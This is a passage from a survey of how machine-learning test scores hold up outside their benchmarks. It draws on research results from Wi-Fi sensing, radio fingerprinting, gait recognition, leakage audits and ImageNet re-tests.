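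Accuracy fell much more with a new person in Varga and Cao's test, where the model trained on only two people, and in Bayik and colleagues' person-by-person task, where the loss was slightly larger than with a new room. The estimates therefore depend on the task and on how many people the model trained on. None of these experiments held out each member of a large group in turn, which would show how much the loss varies from one person to the next.

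The physical argument is also less direct for people than for rooms. Wang and colleagues found that the strength of the radio reflection from the body, relative to the direct signal, was fairly stable across several people, at about 0.01 when the transmitter and receiver were 2 to 4 metres apart. Much of the difference between people may instead come from how they move. Someone who leans forward and then sits down slowly changes the path lengths at a different rate from someone who drops into the chair, so the classifier receives a different signal.

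### When the hardware is the target

Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by its hardware flaws, such as a slight error in the frequency of its oscillator. The received signal mixes these flaws with the effects of the receiver and of the channel, which includes the room, and the training labels don't indicate which of these the network should use.

*Exposing the Fingerprint* (Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network could tell which of 20 software radios was transmitting. The radios, at Northeastern University, all had the same radio circuitry. When each radio had its own antenna, the network identified the transmitter almost perfectly on the day of training but only 5% of the time on any other day, no better than guessing. When the radios took turns on one antenna, accuracy fell from 83% on the day of training to 9% on other days.

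Al-Shawabka and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to recognise the channel between each radio and the receiver. They had good evidence that the channel mattered. On a larger dataset from DARPA, the US defence research agency, they tested 50 Wi-Fi devices using signals from a day not included in the training data. Correcting the signals for the estimated channel raised accuracy from under 2%, about what guessing would achieve, to between 17% and 23%.

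One of their own results did not fit this explanation as well. They also connected the radios to the receiver by cable, which removes reflections and keeps people from disturbing the path. Accuracy still fell from 87% on the first day to 30% on the second. That was better than the wireless result, so removing the wireless channel had helped, but the channel could not have caused the drop that remained.

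A change in the radio's settings can lower accuracy just as much. In *Towards a Unified Few-Shot Learning Evaluation Framework for RF Fingerprinting*, Shi, Mahzoon and colleagues used recordings of 25 small devices that use LoRa, a low-power, long-range radio protocol. They trained a network to identify the devices under one configuration and tested it under each of four configurations, where guessing would score 4%.

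| Trained under | Tested: config. 1 | Tested: config. 2 | Tested: config. 3 | Tested: config. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration 1 | 65.25% | 3.93% | 4.13% | 3.28% |
| Configuration 2 | 2.52% | 69.41% | 3.97% | 4.26% |
| Configuration 3 | 3.25% | 5.97% | 58.69% | 8.46% |
| Configuration 4 | 2.10% | 0.82% | 4.26% | 39.67% |
| The three others | 1.90% | 3.44% | 3.51% | 7.15% |

The devices were the same throughout. The network could tell many of them apart under a familiar configuration, but almost none of that ability carried over to a new one. Training on three configurations and testing on the fourth did no better, so the network had not learned a property of the devices that stays the same when the settings change.

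### Switching the radios off and on

AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, suspected that restarting the radios was another cause of the loss of accuracy from one day to the next. Researchers may well switch their radios off between two days of recording, but the earlier papers did not report whether they had. AlHazbi and colleagues set out to separate the effect of a restart from that of the channel.

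The researchers used six transmitters and one receiver, all software radios of the same model, and connected each transmitter to the receiver by cable. In the first experiment, they made 13 rounds of five-minute recordings over three days and switched both radios off and on after every recording. They trained a network on some rounds and tested it on another. Average accuracy was between about 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.17 for guessing among the six transmitters, and training on more rounds did not improve it.

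In the second experiment, they let each transmitter run without interruption for three days, then trained and tested on different stretches of the recording. Accuracy was close to 1, even when days separated the stretches. In the first experiment, accuracy was low when a restart separated two rounds, even if they were recorded close together in time. So restarts lowered accuracy far more than the passing of time did.

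AlHazbi and colleagues interpret the second result as evidence that the fingerprint stays consistent while the radios remain on. But they recorded each transmitter in a single unbroken session, so anything that stayed constant during the session would identify the transmitter perfectly, including some state that the equipment happened to settle into when it was switched on. A network that had learned to recognise only such a state, and nothing lasting about the device, would also be expected to score near 1. Under either interpretation, something in the signal changed at the restart, and the network had been relying on it.

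The experiment could not show which end of the link was responsible, because the researchers restarted the transmitter and the receiver together. *The Chronicles of Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* (Aziz, Huso and colleagues, 2026) reviews two follow-up studies that narrowed down the cause. The first found that reloading the configuration of the radio's programmable chip could change the fingerprint at each new session. The second traced the changes, on both the transmitter and the receiver side, to small timing and phase errors that remain after the radios' clocks synchronise. Connecting the radios to an external clock removed the effect, but this is impractical for most wireless devices in use.

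These findings come from a small group of researchers, two of whom worked on the 2023 experiment, both follow-ups and the review. AlHazbi and colleagues tested only one model of software radio, and the clocks of ordinary Wi-Fi chips may behave differently. They also agree that the channel matters. When a person walked past a wireless link, the received samples briefly changed almost beyond recognition.

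### How a real loss gets the wrong explanation

The accuracy of radio fingerprinting drops sharply from one day to the next. Most researchers in the field attributed this to the channel, which was plausible but only partly right. Between days, the radio may also have been restarted, changed temperature or had a cable plugged in again, and a test in which all of these change at once can't separate their effects. Because they blamed the channel, researchers designed filters and training methods to cope with a changing channel, and these may not help when the radio itself has changed.

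The same caution applies to Wi-Fi sensing. Monjur and colleagues reported that time had little effect on their data, but they trained on the first half of each session and tested on the second half. The routers probably stayed on throughout, so the test gives little evidence of what happens after a week or a power cut. Wang and colleagues changed the location, the receiver and the amount of training data together, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the three.

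Some of the accuracy loss that researchers attribute to walls and furniture might come from the receiver's amplifier, even though the room's effect has the clearest physical basis. The amplifier's gain control responds to the strength of the incoming signal, which depends on the room. Researchers could check this by applying Portner and colleagues' correction to recordings from several rooms and measuring how much of the loss remains. A developer may need recordings from many more buildings if the walls cause the loss, but dividing each packet by its average might be enough if the amplifier does.

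## The view that larger and more varied data close the gap

Rooms, people and hardware alter the signal in many ways, and one response is to record far more of all three. A network trained in one room can rely on the effects of that room's furniture, but with data from a thousand rooms, only patterns that hold in most of them help much. On this view, accuracy collapses in new conditions because researchers have trained on small, uniform datasets, and larger, more varied ones will fix the problem.

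Gait recognition from video is a good place to test the claim, because researchers in that field did collect the data.

### From CASIA-B to GREW

For years, researchers compared gait recognition methods mainly on two datasets recorded in controlled conditions: CASIA-B, from 2006, and OU-MVLP, which has 10,307 people. The best methods reached about 90% rank-1 accuracy on both. *Gait Recognition in the Wild* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes GREW, a dataset first released in 2021 and recorded in much less controlled conditions. It draws on nearly 3,500 hours of video from 882 cameras in public places, and twenty annotators spent three months linking 128,671 walks to 26,345 people. Gait3D, with 4,000 people and 39 cameras, followed in 2022.

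The table gives rank-1 accuracy for six methods that work from silhouettes, with the two most recent at the bottom. In the last column, the gallery also contains 233,857 walks by people who are not test subjects.

| Method | CASIA-B | OU-MVLP | Gait3D | GREW | GREW, enlarged gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaitSet | 83.6% | 87.0% | 36.7% | 46.3% | 42.0% |
| GaitPart | 87.5% | 88.4% | 28.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
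| CSTL | 91.9% | 90.2% | 11.7% | 48.5% | 44.3% |
| GaitGL | 91.8% | 89.7% | 29.7% | 50.8% | 46.7% |
| GaitBase | 89.7% | 90.8% | 64.6% | 60.1% | – |
| SPOSGait | 92.1% | 92.3% | 64.9% | 74.8% | 68.6% |

The older methods' accuracy fell from about 90% on CASIA-B to about 50% on GREW because the GREW test was harder, not because the methods failed to transfer. Guo and colleagues retrained them on 20,000 people from GREW, 270 times as many as they had trained on in CASIA-B, before testing them on 6,000 others.

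Gallery size accounts for part of the difficulty. SPOSGait scored 83.2% when Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,000 people and 74.8% on all 6,000. But the same methods score about 90% on OU-MVLP, which has more than 5,000 test subjects, so gallery size can't explain most of the fall in accuracy outside the laboratory. The rest presumably comes from uncontrolled viewpoints, people who block one another, and poor silhouettes. Software can cut a walker out of a fixed laboratory background almost perfectly, but it makes more errors on a crowded street.

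### What produced the recovery

Guo and colleagues varied the amount of training data. SPOSGait identified 32.6% of the test walks when trained on 1,000 subjects and 74.8% when trained on 20,000, an average gain of almost 10 percentage points for each doubling. This is the best single piece of evidence for this view.

More data did not help every method, however. TS-CNN, an older network that works from a single averaged silhouette per walk, rose only from 9.5% to 13.6% over the same range. GEINet, another network of this kind, showed no clear gain.

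The improvement from GaitGL's 50.8% to SPOSGait's 74.8% also can't be due to more data, since both trained on the same 20,000 people. Guo and colleagues tested which parts of SPOSGait mattered by removing them. Shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and make deep networks easier to train, raised accuracy from 53.4% to 70.1%. Adding flipped and rotated copies of the silhouettes raised it to 74.8%. The training objective also mattered. A network trained only to place walks by the same person closer together than walks by different people scored 62.5%, while one trained to identify each of the 20,000 training subjects scored 74.4%.

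These changes would have seemed to bring little or no benefit on CASIA-B, where SPOSGait beats GaitGL by only 0.3 points and GaitBase trails GaitGL by 2. On Gait3D, GaitBase leads GaitGL by 35 points. The large datasets therefore gave networks more to learn from and also let researchers see which designs worked. CASIA-B was no longer useful for comparing designs because every good method scored close to the maximum.

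Clothing remains a weak point in the training data. Cai, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *BarbieGait*, note that even CCPG, a dataset built to study changes of clothes, has only seven clothing conditions per person. They recorded 521 people, copied each one's proportions and joint movements onto a virtual figure, and dressed every figure in 100 random outfits, producing 1.2 million synthetic walks. A network they designed for the problem set new records on GREW and Gait3D. But each figure repeats the motion from only three recorded walks, whatever it is wearing, so the synthetic data can't show how a heavy coat or boots change someone's stride.

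### Street data from a single day

A good score on GREW shows that a network trained on street video can recognise new people in street video, but not that it will work in another city or a month later. Guo and colleagues used different cameras for the training and test subjects, which is stricter than most tests on Wi-Fi data. But they recorded the whole dataset on one day in July 2020, so most people presumably wore the same clothes and carried the same things in the probe and gallery walks.

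The results by type of luggage suggest that this matters. On CASIA-B, a bag lowers accuracy because people in the gallery aren't carrying one. On GREW, SPOSGait recognised 79.5% of people with a handbag and 74.5% of those with a backpack, but only 62.3% of those carrying nothing. The most likely explanation is that the same bag appears in both silhouettes and helps to identify its owner. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that the network recognised women more accurately than men because women's clothes and hairstyles vary more. Some of the 74.8% therefore probably depends on cues that would be gone the next day, and the same doubt applies to the Karlsruhe study.

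### Testing on a dataset the network has never seen

Direct transfer is a stricter test, in which researchers train a network on one dataset and test it on another without further training. The gallery still comes from the new dataset.

In *MHRGait*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained many methods on CCPG, which has 200 people, and tested them on two other datasets. These were CASIA-B\*, a version of CASIA-B with improved silhouettes, and SUSTech1K, which has 1,050 people and includes night scenes and partly hidden walkers. Accuracy fell most for GaitTR, which works from joint positions. It averages 90.2% on CASIA-B\* when trained there and 4.4% when trained on CCPG, not far above the 2% expected from guessing.

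Ye, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *Identity World Model*, ran the same kind of test with a larger training set, CCGR-MINI, which has 970 people, 33 camera angles and 53 combinations of clothing, luggage and other conditions. Three networks appear in both studies, so their results can be compared.

| Network | Test data | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on CCPG | Trained on CCGR-MINI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
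| GaitBase | SUSTech1K | 76.1% | 16.8% | 48.0% |
| DeepGaitV2 | SUSTech1K | 82.3% | 38.4% | 51.7% |
| BigGait | SUSTech1K | – | 56.4% | 85.6% |
| GaitBase | CASIA-B\*, in a coat | 78.0% | 30.4% | 33.9% |
| DeepGaitV2 | CASIA-B\*, in a coat | 78.6% | 50.2% | 36.6% |
| BigGait | CASIA-B\*, in a coat | – | 33.6% | 58.4% |

All three networks scored 13 to 31 points higher on SUSTech1K when trained on the larger and more varied dataset. This strongly supports the view, although the figures come from two research groups that may have set up their tests slightly differently. The coat results were less consistent, and DeepGaitV2 did 14 points worse with the larger dataset, perhaps because CCPG concentrates on changes of clothing. Accuracy in new conditions seems to depend on whether the training data vary in the same way as those conditions.

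The table also suggests that training on ordinary images first may help. BigGait builds on a vision network that had already been trained on a huge collection of them. Its successor, BiggerGait, reached 93.8% on SUSTech1K after training on CCGR-MINI, while DeepGaitV2, which starts from scratch and uses only silhouettes, reached 51.7% with the same gait data. BiggerGait's advantage may come from the earlier training, the colour video or both.

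BiggerGait's advantage over DeepGaitV2 disappeared when people changed their whole outfit. On that part of the CCPG dataset, BiggerGait scored 23.2% after training on a different dataset, CCGR-MINI, and DeepGaitV2 scored 23.0%. When Ye and colleagues trained BiggerGait on CCPG itself, it scored 89.8%.

Ye and colleagues tried to supply the missing variety artificially. They used an image editor to dress each training subject in plain grey and turn them to face other ways, then trained a network to predict the features of the edited images from the original video. Their system, IDWorld, reached 95.0% on SUSTech1K and 39.4% on the full change of outfit in CCPG. The improvement to 39.4% came on a test that was not entirely new to the system, because they had used CCPG data to set the rule for weighting its different predictions. The SUSTech1K result does not have this problem.

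### Seventy people at a hundred metres

*GaitFace* (Komaty, Luevano and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a score of 95% on an unseen dataset means the problem is nearly solved. With border control in mind, the researchers filmed 70 volunteers outdoors at distances of up to 100 metres, from the ground and from the third floor of a building. They held a second session several weeks later. They took the gallery from the first session and the probes from the second, and compared each probe only with gallery walks in other directions.

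They tested four published networks without retraining them. The table gives rank-1 accuracy for normal walking, averaged over directions. Guessing would score about 1.4%.

| Network | Training data | Third-floor camera | Ground-floor cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaitBase | GREW | 26.8% | 21.0% |
| DeepGaitV2 | GREW | 24.5% | 28.7% |
| GaitGL | CASIA-B | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| BiggerGait | CCPG | 8.8% | 3.2% |

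GaitBase found the right person among 6,000 in 60% of searches on GREW. In this test, it had only 70 candidates and found the right person in about a quarter of searches. Training on data collected outside the laboratory did not make it reliable on unseen data of that kind.

Both networks trained on GREW did at least twice as well as the other two, which is consistent with this view. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the networks differ in design and GaitGL is far smaller than the rest. Komaty and colleagues attribute BiggerGait's poor result to its use of colour video, which differs more between CCPG and their own recordings than silhouettes do. A direct-transfer score on one pair of datasets is also a poor guide to the score on another. BiggerGait had the best result of any earlier method on SUSTech1K when Ye and colleagues trained it on CCGR-MINI,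 but the worst result here when trained on CCPG.

Defenders of larger datasets can answer that GREW has no walks recorded weeks apart at 100 metres, and that a dataset that included them would help. They may well be right, but this reply also makes their view hard to refute, because they can blame any failure on a condition missing from the training data. The view's practical value depends on how many such conditions there are and what it would cost to record them.

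### Pooling fourteen Wi-Fi datasets

Wi-Fi researchers have nothing as large as GREW, but Jiang, Yan and colleagues combined 14 public datasets into a pool of 1.3 million samples in *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters* (2025). Few of the samples have usable labels for any one task, so the researchers first pretrained a network on the signal alone. They cut each two-second clip of CSI into 600 small patches, hid 80% of them and trained the network to fill in the gaps. They then trained it further on labelled recordings for a particular task, and tested it on a person or room absent from all the training data.

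The table compares networks trained from scratch with pretrained ones. The last column gives the pretrained network's accuracy on familiar people and rooms.

| Task | Change | From scratch | Pretrained | Pretrained, familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRF55, 55 activities | New person | 18.5% | 31.1% | 77.6% |
| XRF55, 55 activities | New room | 6.8% | 19.8% | 77.6% |
| Widar3.0, 9 gestures | New person | 54.7% | 67.5% | 91.5% |
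| Widar3.0, 9 gestures | New room | 33.5% | 41.2% | 91.5% |
| GaitID, 11 people | New walking path | 92.7% | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| GaitID, 11 people | New room | 50.4% | 66.1% | 98.6% |

Pretraining raised accuracy in every one of these tests and in two more on another dataset, by between 2.2 and 15.7 percentage points, but most of the gap remains. On GaitID, which identifies people by their walk, the best system's accuracy still falls from 98.6% to 66.1% in a new room, and on XRF55 it gets four out of five activities wrong.

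The improvement doesn't depend on including Widar3.0 in the pretraining data. When Jiang and colleagues left it out, accuracy was 65.8% on a new person and 38.6% in a new room, only slightly lower than before. Using a network with nearly six times as many parameters raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. They conclude that performance is limited by a shortage of data.

They also found that accuracy on Widar3.0 rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of pretraining data, with no sign yet of levelling off. If $N$ is the number of samples, the trend is roughly

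$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} N$$

The pretrained network matched one trained from scratch at about 13,000 samples. Increasing the pool a hundredfold from there, to its full size, added 12.8 points of accuracy on new people and 7.7 points in a new room, so $b$ is about 6.4 for people and 3.9 for rooms. Jiang and colleagues hope for a pool tens or hundreds of times larger. If the trend held, another hundredfold increase would bring accuracy to about 80% on new people but only 49% in a new room. This is a rough extrapolation from two data points, but it suggests that quantity alone won't make the system work in a stranger's house.

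The extrapolation may be too pessimistic, for two reasons. First, Jiang and colleagues shrank the pool by sampling at random, which reduces the number of recordings but keeps most of the rooms and devices. They did not measure the effect of adding rooms, and the variety of recordings may matter more than their number. Second, their new-room test on Widar3.0 used recordings from only two rooms, so all the labelled data came from one room. Accuracy might be much higher with labelled gestures from fifty rooms.

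The pool is also less varied than its size suggests. At least nine of the 14 datasets were recorded with the same model of network card. When Jiang and colleagues pretrained on recordings at 5 GHz and tested at 2.4 GHz, accuracy rose from 17.8% to 40.2% on new people but stayed at about 17% in a new room.

None of these datasets was recorded from ordinary network traffic. To get a steady stream of measurements, researchers usually send extra packets at a fixed rate, which can cut a network's throughput by more than 40%. In ordinary traffic, packets arrive irregularly, at rates from about ten to several thousand a second, and vary in type and bandwidth. Dong, Yang and Srivastava (2025), in *FuseFi*, found no public dataset recorded from such traffic, so they made one. A model they designed for irregular data performed competitively with a reference system that had fixed-rate packets. This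 gives the view some support, because data of the right kind helped. But a developer who pooled every earlier public dataset would still have no examples of how a customer's network normally behaves.

### A few labelled examples from the new place

In all of these tests, the system must work as soon as it is installed. An installer could instead spend a few minutes recording examples on site and use them to adjust the model. A small amount of data from the room where the system will be used may help more than a large amount from other rooms.

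Zhao, Liu and Wang (2026), in *CSI-Agent*, measured how much this helps. They first tried CORAL, an established method that uses unlabelled recordings from the new setting to match their overall statistics to those of the training data. On the CSI-Bench dataset, CORAL reached a macro-F1 of 0.98 on familiar devices and 0.27 on new ones. A plain network with no adaptation scored 0.25 on the new devices. Averaged over five kinds of change, CORAL scored less than 0.01 higher than no adaptation.

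Labelled examples made a much bigger difference. CSI-Agent starts from the average features of each activity in the original training data and shifts them all by the overall difference between the old and new recordings. It then fits a simple classifier to the shifted averages and the new labelled examples. It does this for three versions of the signal and blends the results, using a language model to determine from summary statistics whether one version should get more weight for each activity. Replacing the language model with a simple rule lowered the average score only modestly, from 0.49 to 0.46.

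The table gives macro-F1 for a plain network and for CSI-Agent with one or five labelled examples of each activity.

| Change | Activities | Plain network, familiar conditions | Plain network, new conditions | One example each | Five examples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New devices (CSI-Bench) | 5 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| New person and room (CSI-Bench) | 5 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
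| New people (WiAR) | 16 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| New rooms (WiMANS) | 6 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| New room (SignFi) | 50 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

In SignFi, a network that was useless in the new room became accurate after calibration with one example of each sign, so the signal already contained the information it needed. But on CSI-Bench, five examples of each activity recovered only a third of the drop in score on new devices, and less on new combinations of person and room. An installer cannot tell from the initial score how much calibration will help, because SignFi had the lowest score before calibration and the highest after it.

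These scores may be somewhat too high. CSI-Agent calculates its shift from all the unlabelled recordings in the new setting, including those Zhao and colleagues test it on, whereas a newly installed system would have only a few. SignFi has only ten recordings of each sign in the new room, so the calibration and test recordings may well come from the same session. The study doesn't show whether a calibration would still work after a week, a rearranged living room or a power cut.

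An operator also cannot rely on the system to signal that it needs recalibrating. In new settings on CSI-Bench, between 50% and 69% of the predictions the plain network made with confidence above 0.9 were wrong.

### What ten minutes of calibration buys

If accuracy depends so heavily on calibration, a system has no single "accuracy in use". The same product has one accuracy for an operator who does no calibration and another for an operator who supplies five examples of everything, so a fair description has to include the effort as well as the score. The same issue arises with elicitation in tests of frontier models, where the score can depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out the model's capabilities.

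If each labelled recording takes ten seconds, ten minutes yields 60 recordings. That is twelve for each of five activities, but barely one for each of 50 signs. Recording five examples of every sign would take more than 40 minutes. The owner of a sign-language interface might accept that, but someone buying a light switch would not.

Sometimes the operator can't get the examples needed for calibration. A fall detector needs recordings of falls, but nobody will ask a frail patient to fall five times at home. FallDar, one of the datasets in Jiang and colleagues' pool, contains falls staged with volunteers and a robot. An installer could fall in the patient's place, but then the calibration data would come from someone other than the patient. Border control has a similar difficulty. Komaty and colleagues consider it impractical to record the walk of a traveller who registers remotely by phone,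 so the system has to use ordinary surveillance footage as its gallery.

Some operators, such as the coffee-shop attacker in the Karlsruhe study, need almost no effort to collect examples from the site where they use the model. A low score without calibration would therefore understate the risk to people walking past that shop. A company that ships a fall detector to thousands of homes, however, has to plan for the score without calibration.

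## How often benchmark results hold up outside the benchmark

Wi-Fi sensing and gait recognition could be unusually fragile, since a bookcase or a winter coat can change the data so much. To find out whether they are, someone could take a random sample of published test results from across machine learning, repeat each test under the conditions of intended use, and count how many scores held up. Nobody seems to have done this, so it is unknown how often scores fail to hold up outside the benchmark.

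The closest evidence comes from counts of papers with flawed tests, a review of how researchers design benchmarks, and re-tests of particular benchmarks. In the re-tests, scores often moved by ten points or more, sometimes upwards. Model rankings have held up better than scores, though not always.

### Leakage across the sciences

The largest count concerns leakage. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 audits from 17 fields in which researchers had documented errors in their own field's use of machine learning. All 22 audits found leakage, and the errors affected 294 papers. A May 2024 update on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page lists 41 audits, 30 fields and 648 papers.

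Of the 41 audits, 20 give the number of papers they examined, so a rate can be calculated only for those. Together they found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The share ranged from 15% (18 of 122) in one audit of neuroimaging to 100% (17 of 17) in an audit of satellite imaging. The largest audit, of legal research, found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and without it the overall share falls to 48%.

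Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound and do not present it as a coherent sample. Fields use different words for the same errors, which made a systematic search difficult, and most auditors read only the papers, not the code. But people probably audit the fields where they already suspect trouble. The 55% is therefore a poor estimate for machine learning as a whole.

A leak may also do little harm. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) introduced leaks one at a time into 2,047 ordinary tables of data and measured the change in AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). Rescaling the data before splitting them, an error that textbooks warn about, raised AUC by at most 0.005. Choosing between models by their test scores raised it by 0.040 on average.

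A count of leaks can make a field look worse than it is. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a review of 40 studies, found that 25 had selected variables or filled in missing values before splitting the data. By Roth's measurements, many of those leaks may have changed the results very little, although selecting variables before the split does more damage when a dataset has many variables and few patients.

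The effect is much larger when recordings of the same person end up in both the training and test data, as in Varga's Wi-Fi re-analyses. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 papers on diagnosing schizophrenia from electrical activity at the scalp. About 65% had information leakage. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% in papers with leakage and 86% in those without.

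Those papers also differ in other ways, so Racz and Csukly tested the same methods with leaky and clean splits on three public datasets. For a classifier built from decision trees, splitting the data by person instead of by recording segment lowered accuracy from 97.5% to 64.7% on a dataset of 28 people, half of them patients, and from 95.4% to 82.3% on a dataset of 84 people. The leaky split also inflated accuracy by an average of 23 points for a recent model pretrained on a large and varied collection of recordings.

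Reviews of neighbouring fields differ widely on how common data leakage is. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* found that only 2 of 44 studies met all three of its safeguards. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. The second review covered different papers and relied on the studies' own descriptions of their methods, so both could be right. But the gap shows how much these percentages depend on the reviewers' standards.

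### How well designers justify their benchmarks

A test without leaks can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the test is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of benchmarks |
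|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned something researchers disagree about, such as "harmlessness". Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition.

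More than two-thirds of the designers did not compare their benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, the comparison that matters most for judging transfer. As an example of what can go wrong, Bean and colleagues describe benchmarks that reuse questions from a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

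The lack of statistics makes small differences hard to interpret. If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points, even if the questions are a perfect random sample of the kind that matters. Two models that score 80% and 82% may well be equally good.

The review measures how often designers checked their benchmarks, but an unchecked benchmark may still transfer well. The experts' judgements were also somewhat subjective. Two experts who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

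### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare programs that name the object in a picture. In the best-known re-test, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave crowd workers the original instructions, and kept 10,000 images.

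Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 83% to 72%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. The order of the models hardly changed, however, and the new score followed the old one closely. In percent,

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11 \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

so a model with 80% on the old test would get about 69% on the new one. The order was less exact among close competitors. The model in first place dropped to third and the one in fourth rose to first, though both scored 72.2% on the new images.

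Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the original accuracy returned almost exactly. With 10,000 images, chance could explain only about one point of the drop. Overfitting was a more plausible explanation, because developers had spent years tuning their models on the same test images. But overfitting should have made the newest models, which came after the most tuning, lose the most accuracy, and they lost slightly less than older ones. Roth cites the same drop as evidence that reusing the test set had inflated the old scores, which is the explanation that Recht and colleagues argue against.

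The difference between 83% and 72% may come from how strictly crowd workers selected photographs rather than from overfitting, which could be corrected. If so, each figure is the model's accuracy on pictures of a certain difficulty, and neither is its true accuracy at recognising objects. Nobody has established how difficult the pictures in any given use will be.

### Where one score stops predicting another

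Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely this regularity holds in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained and evaluated more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on data that differed, such as satellite images from later years or wildlife photographs from new cameras. After they stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, the models fell close to a single line in most cases. For the satellite images, accuracy on the familiar data accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on the new data. Changing the network design or adding more training data of the same kind moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

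The pattern did not hold for tissue samples from different hospitals, which stain and scan their slides in different ways. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumour in small patches of breast cancer tissue, using samples from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new hospital, so someone choosing among them could not have told from the familiar score which ones would work there.

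Training on heavily altered copies of the images narrowed this range but did not eliminate it. These were research models, not products in clinical use. The problem is not limited to tissue slides. Kapoor and Narayanan mention pneumonia models that failed on images from a second hospital because the two hospitals produced images in subtly different ways.

A model that does better than another on familiar data can even do worse than it on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this reversal.

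Testing a model on one unfamiliar dataset does not show how well it will do on others, either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets of related tasks. One model scored 96.1% on data like its training data, 86.0% on one outside dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

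Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether success on one outside dataset goes with success on the others. Better models tend to do better everywhere, so the researchers first removed the effect of the score on familiar data. They found no consistent pattern in what remained. Scores on the same two datasets could rise and fall together for one model but move in opposite directions for another. The models are old and small by current standards, and the researchers fine-tuned them on at most 128 examples, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier models. However, BiggerGait's uneven results across gait datasets support the general finding.

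### A benchmark that scored models too low

Errors in a benchmark can also hide a model's ability. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks, in which faculty and graduate researchers compared the questions, the official solutions and the models' answers. Most of the supposed mistakes they audited came from errors in the official solutions, faulty grading or ambiguous questions.

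The experts corrected the solutions and repaired or removed the bad questions. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark. The corrected scores cover only the questions that the experts kept, so part of the rise may come from dropping questions the model had been marked wrong on. Even so, anyone who relied on the first scores would have thought the model much weaker at physics than it was.

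### Rankings and levels

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, draws on results like ImageNet's to argue that benchmarks drove progress in machine learning even though their use broke the statistical rules for handling test data. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he accepts most of the usual complaints, including that developers exploit quirks in the test data and that results often fail to transfer. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

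Hardt's explanation is that a benchmark can rank models well even when its scores are a poor guide to accuracy on other data. Accuracy changes from one dataset to the next, even between similar ones, but the better model usually stays ahead. His most striking evidence is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When researchers trained the main model designs from the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adds that the gains from one design to the next were also similar.

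This shows that a better *design* tends to be better on other data after retraining, but not that a model already trained on ImageNet would keep its rank on new data. Work by Recht and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues supports the second claim for many kinds of change. There are exceptions in sensing, such as the two methods that swapped ranks in Wang and colleagues' gesture tests.

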